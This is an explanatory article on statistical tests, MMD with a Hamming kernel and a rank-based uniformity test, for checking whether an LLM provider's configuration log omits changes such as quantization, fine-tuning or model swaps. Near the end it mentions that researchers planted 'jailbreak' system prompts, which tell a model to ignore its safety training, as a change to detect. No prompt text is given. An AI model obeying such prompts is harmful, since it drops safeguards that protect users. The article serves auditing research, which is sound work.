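# Testing a model's outputs to check whether its provider's configuration log is complete

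## Why a configuration log cannot prove its own completeness

Most people use a large language model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and answers prompts sent over the internet. An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one named model. The answers depend on many things besides the model's name, and the provider can change nearly all of them without telling anyone.

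A configuration log is an append-only public record in which the provider enters each change to what it serves. Standard cryptography can show that nobody has deleted or reworded an entry, but it can't show that the log is complete, meaning that every change has an entry. A change that the provider made but didn't enter, whether deliberately or by mistake, is an omission. Outsiders looking for omissions have to work mainly from the service's answers, and they need statistical methods because a language model's output is partly random.

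### What determines an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule. If token *i* has logit *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

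$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. Another common setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability.

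The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, about −0.31 for the first token in the example. Some services return log probabilities along with the text. According to OpenAI's API reference, a customer can request up to 20 per position. Tests that use log probabilities are called grey-box tests, and tests that use only the returned text are called black-box tests. Customers can't count on having log probabilities or control of the temperature. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

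The served configuration is everything that determines a service's answers. It includes:

- the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model;
- the numerical precision at which the machines store and multiply those weights (providers can save money by rounding them to fewer bits, which is called quantization);
- the system prompt, instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text;
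- the sampling settings, such as temperature;
- filters on prompts or answers;
- routing, which decides what machine or model variant handles a request;
- the serving software, down to the low-level code that runs on the graphics processors.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table below shows how the announcement might look as an entry in a configuration log. The first four rows come from the announcement, and the last two are hypothetical.

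| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Date | 25 September 2026 |
| Models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Part changed | Image encoding |
| Description | Fix for a bug that degraded image understanding |
| Configuration before | Hash of the old served configuration |
| Configuration after | Hash of the new served configuration |

### What the log's proofs cover

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. In *RFC 9162*, an experimental specification for public logs of web certificates, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling arrange the hashes of a log's entries in a tree. Neighbouring hashes are combined into new hashes, level by level, until a single hash, the root, represents the whole list. In their example with seven entries, the first four combine into a value *k*, the last three into a value *l*, and the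 root is the hash of *k* and *l*. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For the fourth entry, the log's operator supplies the hash of the third, the combined hash of the first two, and *l*. The checker combines these with its own hash of the fourth entry and compares the result with the published root. A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Anyone who saved the root when the log had four entries already has *k*, because *k* was that root. The operator supplies *l*, and the checker confirms that *k* and *l* hash to the new root. If the operator had deleted or reworded any of the first four entries, the new tree would have a different value in place of *k*, and the check would fail. Both kinds of proof are small even for large logs. A consistency proof for a log with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

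Both proofs are computed from the list of entries, so neither can reveal a change that nobody entered. Suppose two providers have identical logs. One then replaces its 16-bit weights with 4-bit weights and enters nothing, while the other leaves its service alone. Their logs are still identical, so the roots match, both providers can produce the same proofs, and no calculation on the logs can show which one changed its weights. An honest provider's log can also be incomplete, because a provider can't enter a change it hasn't noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' answers and went undetected for weeks.

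An operator can also show different versions of the log to different readers, and each version will pass its own checks. This limit of the proofs matters more for a log that the provider runs itself. Laurie and colleagues leave the problem outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers of a provider's own log would need to compare the roots they received.

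### How web certificates handle the same gap

A web certificate is a signed file in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. If an authority issues one to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Public certificate logs let domain owners look for certificates they never requested, but here too an authority could issue a certificate without logging it.

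The fix is for browsers to refuse any certificate that arrives without a signed timestamp, which a log returns when it accepts a certificate. Laurie and colleagues describe this as the scheme's eventual intent, since it would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Apple and Google's Chrome now publish lists of the logs they recognise. The company SSLMate monitors every log that either platform rates as usable, and claims that it will therefore detect any certificate the platforms' validators accept. An authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but it is of little use if browsers refuse it.

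*Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem* (VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues, 2016) measured what the logs missed when logging was still mostly voluntary. It gathered certificates from eight sources, including scans of the whole older (IPv4) internet address space, scans of domain lists and passively monitored traffic. The logs held 90.5% of the nearly 17 million valid, browser-trusted certificates it found. The missing share varied by issuer. The logs lacked 29.6% of the certificates from GoDaddy, a large issuer, but held all of those from Let's Encrypt, which logged everything as a matter of policy. Few of these gaps can have broken a rule, since Chrome then required logging only for one premium class of certificate and for one authority, Symantec. About 6.8 million logged certificates appeared in no other source, so outside observation could reveal missing entries but could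 not have shown that there were none.

A browser can refuse a certificate because it holds the certificate and can check the timestamp that comes with it. A user of an AI service holds only an answer, which many different configurations could have produced, and has nothing to look up in the log. A cryptographic proof attached to each answer would give the user something to check. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) review two such schemes. zkLLM needs several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC needs far less computation, but it still works only if the provider cooperates.

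The remaining option is the counterpart of scanning, in which outsiders collect the service's outputs and compare them with the log. This is harder than it was for certificates, because anyone can inspect a certificate that is missing from the logs, whereas a shift in a model's answers might be due to chance.

### What providers publish now

Providers already disclose some changes, in three main forms. Changelogs are the most readable. In its entry on the image-encoding bug, OpenAI named the affected models and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Other entries cover chat-latest, a model name that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI announced updates to the model behind that name on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but did not describe how each new model differed from the old one.

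Dated or versioned model names imply that the model behind the name will not change. In June 2025 Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that if OpenAI changed a model in its API, it would release it under a new name. He named chatgpt-4o-latest as an exception. This commitment does not cover the whole served configuration. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept their names through the September fix, although their answers to prompts with images will have changed.

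Fingerprint fields are the closest thing to an automatic record. Several services attach a short string named system_fingerprint to their responses, which Microsoft defines as representing the backend configuration that the model runs with. According to xAI's *Fingerprint*, a page in its Grok documentation, the string changes whenever any part of the backend does, including model parameters, server settings and infrastructure. If that holds, a new fingerprint without a matching log entry would strongly suggest that the log is missing a change. But the provider generates the string, and a customer can't derive it from the configuration to check it. The string may also vary when nothing has changed. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, reports four requests to the now outdated gpt-3.5-turbo that returned one fingerprint three times and a different one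 once. The requests may have reached machines with different setups, in which case a new fingerprint doesn't show when a configuration changed.

None of these disclosures is a configuration log in the full sense. OpenAI's changelog entries from July to November 2026, for instance, have dates and descriptions but no hashes, so a reader can't use the changelog to check that an old entry still has its original wording.

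### How a test decides that something changed

Suppose a tester asks an endpoint the same yes-or-no question 100 times in March and 100 times in April, and gets 70 yeses and then 55. The model draws its tokens at random, so the two counts would probably have differed even if nothing had changed. The tester needs to know whether a gap of 15 is more than chance would produce.

A permutation test starts from the null hypothesis that March's and April's answers come from the same distribution. If that is true, the month on each answer is an arbitrary label, and shuffling the labels should make no difference. The tester pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value, here about 0.04, is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the gap between the actual March and April answers.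 The tester doesn't need a theory of how the model's answers should vary.

The tester chooses a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and reports a change when the p-value falls below it. The cut-off sets the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a change when there was none. In the example, the tester would report a change with a cut-off of 0.05 but not with 0.01.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a change that did occur. It depends on the size of the change and the number of samples. If the true rate of yes answers fell from 70% to 55%, a test with 100 answers a month and a cut-off of 0.05 would detect the change only about half the time. With 400 answers a month, it would detect it about 99% of the time. A test that reports no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, unless it had high power to detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues (2026)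 look for tests that minimise the sum of the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a real change.

Lowering the cut-off reduces both false alarms and power, so it is hard to compare two tests at a single cut-off. Researchers therefore often report the ROC AUC, which measures how well a test separates changed from unchanged models across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison involving a changed model looks more suspicious than one involving an unchanged model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calculating it requires models whose history is known. For their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues made their own alterations to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They then ran 1,000 comparisons of each original with itself and 1,000 of the original with each altered version. The score has a drawback for monitoring, because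 it includes cut-offs with false-alarm rates too high for a test run every hour.

### Change tests and identity tests

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) expresses two separate questions about an endpoint in one mathematical form. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a reference source gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the same probability for the endpoint under test. The null hypothesis is that *P* and *Q* agree on the prompts the tester chose. A rejection means that the two sources answer differently on at least one of those prompts. The test cannot detect a difference that appears only on other prompts, or a configuration change that leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

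The tester's choice of reference, *P*, determines what the test checks. In a change test, *P* is the same endpoint at an earlier time, and the tester checks whether the service has changed since then. In an identity test, *P* is a trusted copy of the model that the provider claims to serve, such as open weights that the tester downloads and runs, and the tester checks whether the endpoint serves that model.

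The change test is the more direct way to check completeness because it tests for the event that should have produced a log entry. It also works on closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have. But it can't detect anything that was already in place when the tester took the first sample. If a provider advertises full-precision weights but serves a quantized version from the first day, every later comparison of the endpoint with itself can show no change. An identity test can catch that substitution if the tester can get a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare with.

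## The maximum mean discrepancy test on sampled answers

Counting yeses works only when answers fall into a few categories. If the prompt asks for a paragraph, even an unchanged model will write a different one almost every time, so a tester will find almost no exact repeats between March and April. The tester needs a graded measure of how similar two answers are, and Gao and colleagues build their test on such a measure. If nothing has changed, an April answer should resemble a March answer about as closely as it resembles another April answer.

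The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a maximum answer length.
2. Sample answers to those prompts from both the reference and the endpoint under test, with the same settings.
3. Compute the average similarity within each sample and between the two samples, and combine the averages into one distance.
4. Shuffle the answers between the samples, as with the yeses and noes, to obtain a p-value for that distance.

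Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, which makes 250 answers from each side. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the same numbers when it reproduced the test for comparison with newer methods. In a change test, the tester has to choose the size of the first sample in advance, because they can't query the old configuration after it has been replaced.

### From similarity to distance

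A kernel is a function *k* that takes two answers and returns a similarity score. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show how to turn any suitable kernel into a distance between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *y* and *y′* be independent answers from the reference *P*, and *z* and *z′* independent answers from the endpoint *Q*. The squared distance is

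$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If *P* and *Q* are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

The same quantity has a geometric reading. Every such kernel corresponds to a list of features φ, with *k*(*y*, *y′*) equal to the inner product of φ(*y*) and φ(*y′*), and the formula above gives the squared distance between the average feature lists of the two distributions:

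$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] \right\|^2$$

So a test with a given kernel can detect a change only if the change moves the average of that kernel's features.

The tester has samples and not the distributions themselves, and therefore estimates the three averages. With *n* answers from each side, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,z_j)$$

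The first two sums skip the case *i* = *j*, which would compare an answer with itself. These pairs always match perfectly, so including them would inflate the within-sample averages and make two samples from the same model look different. Without them, the estimate is right on average, although it can be negative. For several prompts, Gao and colleagues set the similarity of answers to different prompts to 0, so only answers to the same prompt count.

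The kernel they recommend is based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. For answers of up to *L* tokens,

$$k_{\text{Hamming}}(y,y') = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers have the same token at position *i* and 0 otherwise. Shorter answers are padded to length *L* with a special token. Dividing by *L* gives identical answers a score of 1.

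### A worked example

Suppose a tester has two-token answers to one prompt. The earlier answers are *ab*, *ab* and *ac*, and the later ones are *ac*, *ac* and *dc*, where each letter is a token. Two answers score 1 if they agree at both positions, 1/2 if they agree at one and 0 if they agree at neither.

Among the earlier answers, the two copies of *ab* score 1 with each other, and each scores 1/2 with *ac*. The average is 2/3. The later answers also average 2/3, since the two copies of *ac* score 1 and each scores 1/2 with *dc*. There are nine pairs between the samples. Each earlier *ab* scores 1/2 with each later *ac* and 0 with *dc*, while the earlier *ac* scores 1 with each later *ac* and 1/2 with *dc*. These add up to 4.5, so the between-sample average is 1/2. The estimate is

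$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} - 2 \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Had the tester let each answer meet itself, the within-sample averages would have been 7/9 and the estimate 5/9.

To find out whether 1/3 is surprising, the tester pools the six answers and splits them into two groups of three in every possible way. There are ten distinct splits, because swapping the two groups makes no difference.

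| Group with *dc* | Other group | Number of splits | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *dc*, *ac*, *ac* | *ab*, *ab*, *ac* | 3 | 1/3 |
| *dc*, *ab*, *ab* | *ac*, *ac*, *ac* | 1 | 1/3 |
| *dc*, *ab*, *ac* | *ab*, *ac*, *ac* | 6 | −2/9 |

The real split is one of the three in the first row. Four of the ten splits score at least 1/3, so the p-value is 0.4. A distance this large would turn up by chance four times in ten, even though the answers appear to have changed, with the first token beginning to vary and the second settling on *c*. Three answers a side are too few for any result to be convincing. The real split is always one of ten, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1 even if the earlier answers had all been *ab* and the later ones all *dc*.

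With 250 answers a side there are far too many splits to list, so the tester draws shuffles at random. The software package that Gao and colleagues distribute uses 100 in its example. Taking the plain share of shuffles as the p-value then causes a small error. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this share usually understates the true p-value by about one divided by the number of shuffles. It can even be exactly 0, which is impossible in a full list, since the real arrangement is always on the list and always ties with itself. The remedy is to count the real arrangement too. If *b* of *w* shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the corrected p-value is

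$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected p-value is exact under certain conditions, chiefly that no shuffle reproduces another or the original arrangement. The correction hardly matters at a cut-off of 0.05, but it matters a good deal to someone who tests every hour and wants one false alarm in a thousand tests. With 100 shuffles and the uncorrected share of shuffles that reach the real distance, this tester would report a change whenever no shuffle reached it, which happens about once in 101 tests even when the service is unchanged. A corrected p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles, which take more computing time but no further queries to the service.

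### Why the Hamming kernel does well on small samples

Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming kernel with two others. The one-hot kernel gives 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise:

$$k_{\text{one-hot}}(y,y') = \mathbf{1}\{y = y'\}$$

The all-substrings kernel runs through every possible string *s*, multiplies the number of times *s* occurs in one answer by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products:

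$$k_{\text{all}}(y,y') = \sum_{s} n_s(y)\, n_s(y')$$

Both kernels are universal, so the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Given enough samples, a test with either kernel will detect any difference between the distributions.

The Hamming kernel lacks this property. Its features record which token is at each position, so their averages are the frequencies of each token at each position. Suppose a model used to answer *ab* half the time and *cd* half the time, and now answers *ad* half the time and *cb* half the time. Both answers are new, but the first token is still *a* or *c* with equal probability, and the second is still *b* or *d* with equal probability. The Hamming MMD is therefore 0, and the test cannot detect the change however many samples it uses. With the one-hot kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of each answer,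 which here is 1.

The Hamming kernel works better in practice because samples are small and the number of possible answers is enormous. Ten paragraphs from the same model will usually contain no duplicates. The one-hot kernel then gives 0 for every pair, within and between the samples, so the estimated distance is 0 whether or not the model has changed. The Hamming kernel can still use every pair, since two different paragraphs will often share a token at some position. It requires estimating only the token frequencies at 50 positions, and ten answers supply up to 500 tokens. Gretton and colleagues describe the general trade-off that a kernel must be rich enough to separate different distributions but restrictive enough for its estimate to converge quickly as samples accumulate.

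The Hamming kernel misses changes that rearrange tokens but leave the token frequencies at every position the same. This limitation matters less because quantizing or retraining a model is unlikely to preserve those frequencies, and Gao and colleagues found that such changes usually shift them. For a 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the Hamming test had 93% power on a mix of Wikipedia prompts in five languages, while the one-hot test had 5%, no better than its permitted rate of false alarms. On coding prompts the one-hot test reached 77%, probably because a short function has fewer plausible versions than a paragraph does, so answers repeat more often.

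Answer length matters for the same reason. With 250 answers in each sample, the power of the one-hot test and of two classical tests that also count exact matches rose slightly as Gao and colleagues lengthened the answers from one token to five, then fell steeply for longer answers. The Hamming and all-substrings tests kept much more of their power. The all-substrings kernel was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues ran 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

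The one-hot kernel suits tests with few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to audit services that run AI agents. The method records which of a fixed set of options the model picks in response to each prompt template, so answers repeat often and enough samples will reveal any difference in the choices.

When answers are compared position by position, one extra character at the start can shift everything after it out of line. For example, *cab* contains *ab*, but the two agree at no position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports this problem with a service run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which left out the space at the start of each answer. The Hamming test flagged the service every time, while two other tests had power below 0.2. When the space was restored, the Hamming test's power dropped to 0.211. The test had detected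 a real difference, but a tester who wants to know about the model's weights should rule out formatting differences before drawing conclusions.

To tolerate insertions, Gao and colleagues tried a kernel based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. Its power against the 4-bit Llama-3 8B was only 15%. The kernel computes similarity as *e* raised to minus the number of edits, and two 50-token paragraphs can easily be 40 edits apart. Nearly all the similarities are then practically 0, so this kernel would have the same problem as the one-hot kernel.

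### How much the test detects

A tester cannot learn from any theorem how much power a test on 250 answers will have. Gretton and colleagues show that every test, whatever its kernel, can fail at a fixed sample size, and their construction carries over to language models. Suppose a provider replaces a model with a store of 100 answers per prompt that the model wrote earlier, and returns one at random for each request. A tester who sends the same prompt ten times will get no repeated answers about 63% of the time. When that happens, the ten answers are an ordinary sample from the original model, so no statistic can detect the replacement. With a larger store, the replacement could go undetected in a larger sample.

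The test's power therefore has to be measured in experiments with known changes. Gao and colleagues took five open-weight models from 2024 and compared the full-precision (32-bit) version of each with four altered versions. Three used lower precision, in 16-bit (fp16), 8-bit (int8) and 4-bit (nf4) formats. The fourth added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text. Each prompt asked the model to continue a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. The models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, and the cut-off was 0.05. The researchers ran 100 simulated tests for each comparison and repeated this with ten different sets of 25 prompts.

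At about 10 answers per prompt, the Hamming test's median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely. The table gives power by model, including three models that Gao and colleagues added in an appendix. It also gives the false-alarm rate, measured by comparing each full-precision model with itself.

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | Watermark | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
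| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% | 6% |

False alarms stay close to the intended 5%. Power depends heavily on the model. The test nearly always detected 8-bit versions of the two 70-billion-parameter models, but hardly ever detected those of Llama-3.1 8B or Gemma-2 9B. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reran the test, also with 50 tokens and temperature 1, and found that its power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05. The 77% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the test's power for a particular model.

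The choice of prompts matters almost as much. On Llama-3 8B, Gao and colleagues detected the 8-bit version 11% of the time with English snippets alone and 100% with French ones. They did not find that creative tasks are generally harder to test than constrained ones. Adding prompts helped, provided the number of answers per prompt was held at 10. These figures assume that every request reaches the altered model. If only half did, the squared distance would fall to a quarter.

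The 16-bit versions were the hardest to detect. The Hamming test had little power against them at 10 answers per prompt and improved only slowly with more samples, whereas the tests based on exact matches reached full power by 100 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues conclude that 16-bit and 32-bit models differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. That may be right, but the design of the simulations could also have contributed. The researchers drew answers with replacement from stored pools of 15,000 answers per prompt for the full-precision models and 5,000 for each altered version. On average, a hundred draws contain about one repeated pair if the pool holds 5,000 answers and about a third of a pair if it holds 15,000. These repeats occur only within each sample, because the two samples come from separate pools. A test that counts exact matches could pick up this pattern even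 if the models behaved identically. Either way, the Hamming test would probably miss an unlogged switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, though the switch might still show in the log probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues compare.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a low learning rate, once on Wikipedia text and once on computer code. After a single pass through the examples, or 42 update steps, the test's power exceeded 50% even for the model trained on code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An outsider may therefore detect fine-tuning without guessing its subject. Temperature changes were even easier to detect. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 gave power of at least 97% on all three models they tried.

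To detect swaps of one model for another, the test had to compare characters instead of tokens, because different models divide text into tokens differently. Across 13 models, it detected every swap 100% of the time except within the Llama family, where it detected a replacement of Llama-3.1 70B by the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B only 53% of the time. A provider trying to save money might well choose that kind of swap, so the near-perfect results for unrelated models are less reassuring than they look.

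Comparing characters instead of tokens generally reduces the test's power. A 50-token answer becomes a string of up to about 1,000 characters, and a single word of a different length shifts every character after it. For Llama-3 8B, power to detect the 4-bit version fell from 93% to 38%, and the 8-bit version from 79% to 30%. Many services return only text, so the lower figures often apply. More samples can make up for the loss. With 50 answers per prompt instead of 10, power rose to 100% for the 4-bit version and 96% for the 8-bit version. At 2024 prices, a test of that size cost less than $5.

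In most of these simulations, Gao and colleagues obtained p-values by drawing 1,000 fresh pairs of samples from the original model and recording how far apart they were by chance, rather than by shuffling. This method suits an identity test with a local copy of the model. In a change test on a closed model, the tester has only the answers saved earlier and has to shuffle them. A smaller check on two models, with 100 shuffles per test, gave similar power, but it used only 20 simulated tests per comparison.

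After an alarm, the estimated distance also indicates how large the change is. With 100 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues estimated the squared distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.03, which gives a scale for judging other results. On coding prompts, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was loose (an *R*² of 0.392). The distance doesn't show whether the service became better or worse.

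### When several configurations are permitted

A log may allow more than one configuration at a time. Suppose it states that a provider serves a model at 32-bit precision on some machines and 16-bit on others, and the tester doesn't know which kind a given endpoint uses. A test against the 32-bit weights alone could raise an alarm about an honest 16-bit endpoint. Gao and colleagues faced this problem when they audited 31 commercial endpoints, and their solution was to test the endpoint against each permitted configuration separately and report a deviation only if every test rejects:

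$$\text{report a deviation if } p_1 < \alpha \text{ and } p_2 < \alpha$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the p-values against the two configurations, and α is the cut-off. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α without any correction for running two tests. If the endpoint serves the first configuration, a false alarm requires *p*₁ to fall below α, which has probability at most α. Also requiring *p*₂ to fall below α cannot raise that probability. The same reasoning applies if the endpoint serves the second configuration, and it extends to any number of configurations.

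Requiring both tests to reject reduces power, because an altered service escapes detection whenever either test fails to reject. The rule therefore can't have more power than the weaker test. With a longer list of permitted configurations, an unlogged change is also more likely to resemble one of them. Using Wikipedia prompts, character comparison and two permitted precisions, Gao and colleagues detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B 9% of the time and the watermarked version 30% of the time. When they tested against the 32-bit weights alone, they detected them 38% and 62% of the time. The rule accounts for only part of the drop, because they had also tightened the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01. The choice of prompts could make up for the lost power in some cases. On coding prompts with answers of up to 250 tokens, they detected the 4-bit version every time.

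The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the individual tests. On coding prompts for Llama-3.1 8B, the rule flagged the permitted 32-bit weights in 10% of runs, although the intended rate was 1%. The rule also assumes that the endpoint serves one permitted configuration throughout the test. If the endpoint sends some requests to 32-bit machines and others to 16-bit machines, its outputs match neither reference exactly, and with enough samples both tests could reject them even though the log permits every machine involved. To avoid that, the tester would need a reference sample mixed in the same proportions, so the log would have to record how the provider divides its traffic.

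## Checking that the served model is the one the log names

An identity test compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the configuration that the latest log entry describes. If their answers differ, either the provider changed something after that entry without recording it, or the entry was wrong from the start. The test can't distinguish these two cases or show when a change happened.

The log entry has to contain enough detail for the tester to build the copy. If the provider places a system prompt ahead of each request, the tester needs the text of that prompt as well as the right weights at the right precision. A hash of the prompt would only let a reader confirm a guess at its wording.

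### The rank-based uniformity test

A tester with a local copy of the model can draw as many answers from it as they like without paying the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes a test that uses such a copy. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly.

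To rank the answers, the tester has to turn each one into a number. At each position in an answer, the local copy's probabilities put the whole vocabulary in order, from the most to the least likely next token. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in those orderings:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log R_t(y)$$

Here *R_t*(*y*) is the place of the *t*-th token and *L* is the number of tokens. An answer whose three tokens took first, first and fourth place scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or about 0.46. The local copy supplies all the probabilities, so the service only has to return text. The researchers tested five candidate scores, including the plain log-likelihood of the answer, and chose this one because it best separated a model's answers from those of altered versions.

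Of the *m* local answers to prompt *i*, let *a_i* be the number that score lower than the service's answer and *b_i* the number with the same score. The rank of the service's answer is

$$r_i = \frac{a_i + U_i\, b_i}{m}$$

where *U_i* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose there are four local answers, with scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the service's answer scores 0.5. One local answer scores lower and two tie. If *U_i* comes out as 0.6, the rank is (1 + 0.6 × 2)/4 = 0.55.

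The last step is a Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the *n* ranks depart from even spacing. With *r*₍₁₎ as the smallest rank and *r*₍ₙ₎ as the largest, the statistic is

$$W = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2$$

With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.023, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.613. Four uniform ranks produce a statistic above about 0.44 only 5% of the time, so a tester using a 5% significance level would report a difference for the second set. Ranks crowded near 1 mean that the service is picking tokens that have low probability under the local copy, as it would if someone had raised the temperature.

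Reducing an answer to one number discards information, so the test will miss a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Pooling ranks across prompts can also hide a change. If a new system prompt pushed the ranks into the lower half on some prompts and into the upper half on equally many others, the pooled ranks could still look uniform.

### What the rank test detects

In the simulations, each method used 100 answers from the service. The rank test used one answer to each of 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test used 10 answers to each of 10 prompts. Answers had at most 30 tokens, the temperature was 0.5 and the significance cut-off was 0.05.

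The researchers varied the share of requests that reached the altered model, from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. The table gives these averages for three open-weight models.

| Altered model | Rank test | MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
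| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The test's power against 4-bit Gemma averages 0.392 across substitution rates, but power should be highest when every request reaches the altered model. The test should therefore catch a complete switch at least 39% of the time, and probably much more often. If power rose in a straight line from 5% with no substitution to 100% with full substitution, the average would be 0.525, so the Llama and Mistral scores at 4 bits are compatible with near-certain detection of a complete switch. A test that did no better than its false-alarm rate would average 0.05, and both methods score about that on 8-bit Gemma.

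The averages fall steeply when the provider substitutes the model for only some requests. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the distribution of ranks and a uniform one. If only a third of requests reach the altered model, that distance shrinks to a third, and the tester needs about nine times as many prompts as when all requests reach it.

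The rank test generally outperformed MMD with the same number of service answers, but it also used 10,000 local answers and ten times as many prompts, so its advantage depends on which of these the tester has to pay for. On programming and mathematics prompts, it scored higher than MMD in five of six comparisons with 4-bit models. The exception was 4-bit Gemma on programming prompts, where the rank test scored 0.136 and MMD scored 0.170.

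Hidden system prompts were much easier to detect. The researchers added one of three "jailbreak" prompts, which instruct a model to ignore its safety training, to Mistral and Gemma. Across the six combinations of prompt and model, the rank test averaged between 0.858 and 0.895, and MMD between 0.753 and 0.816. These prompts are meant to transform a model's behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how well either test would detect a short, harmless addition.

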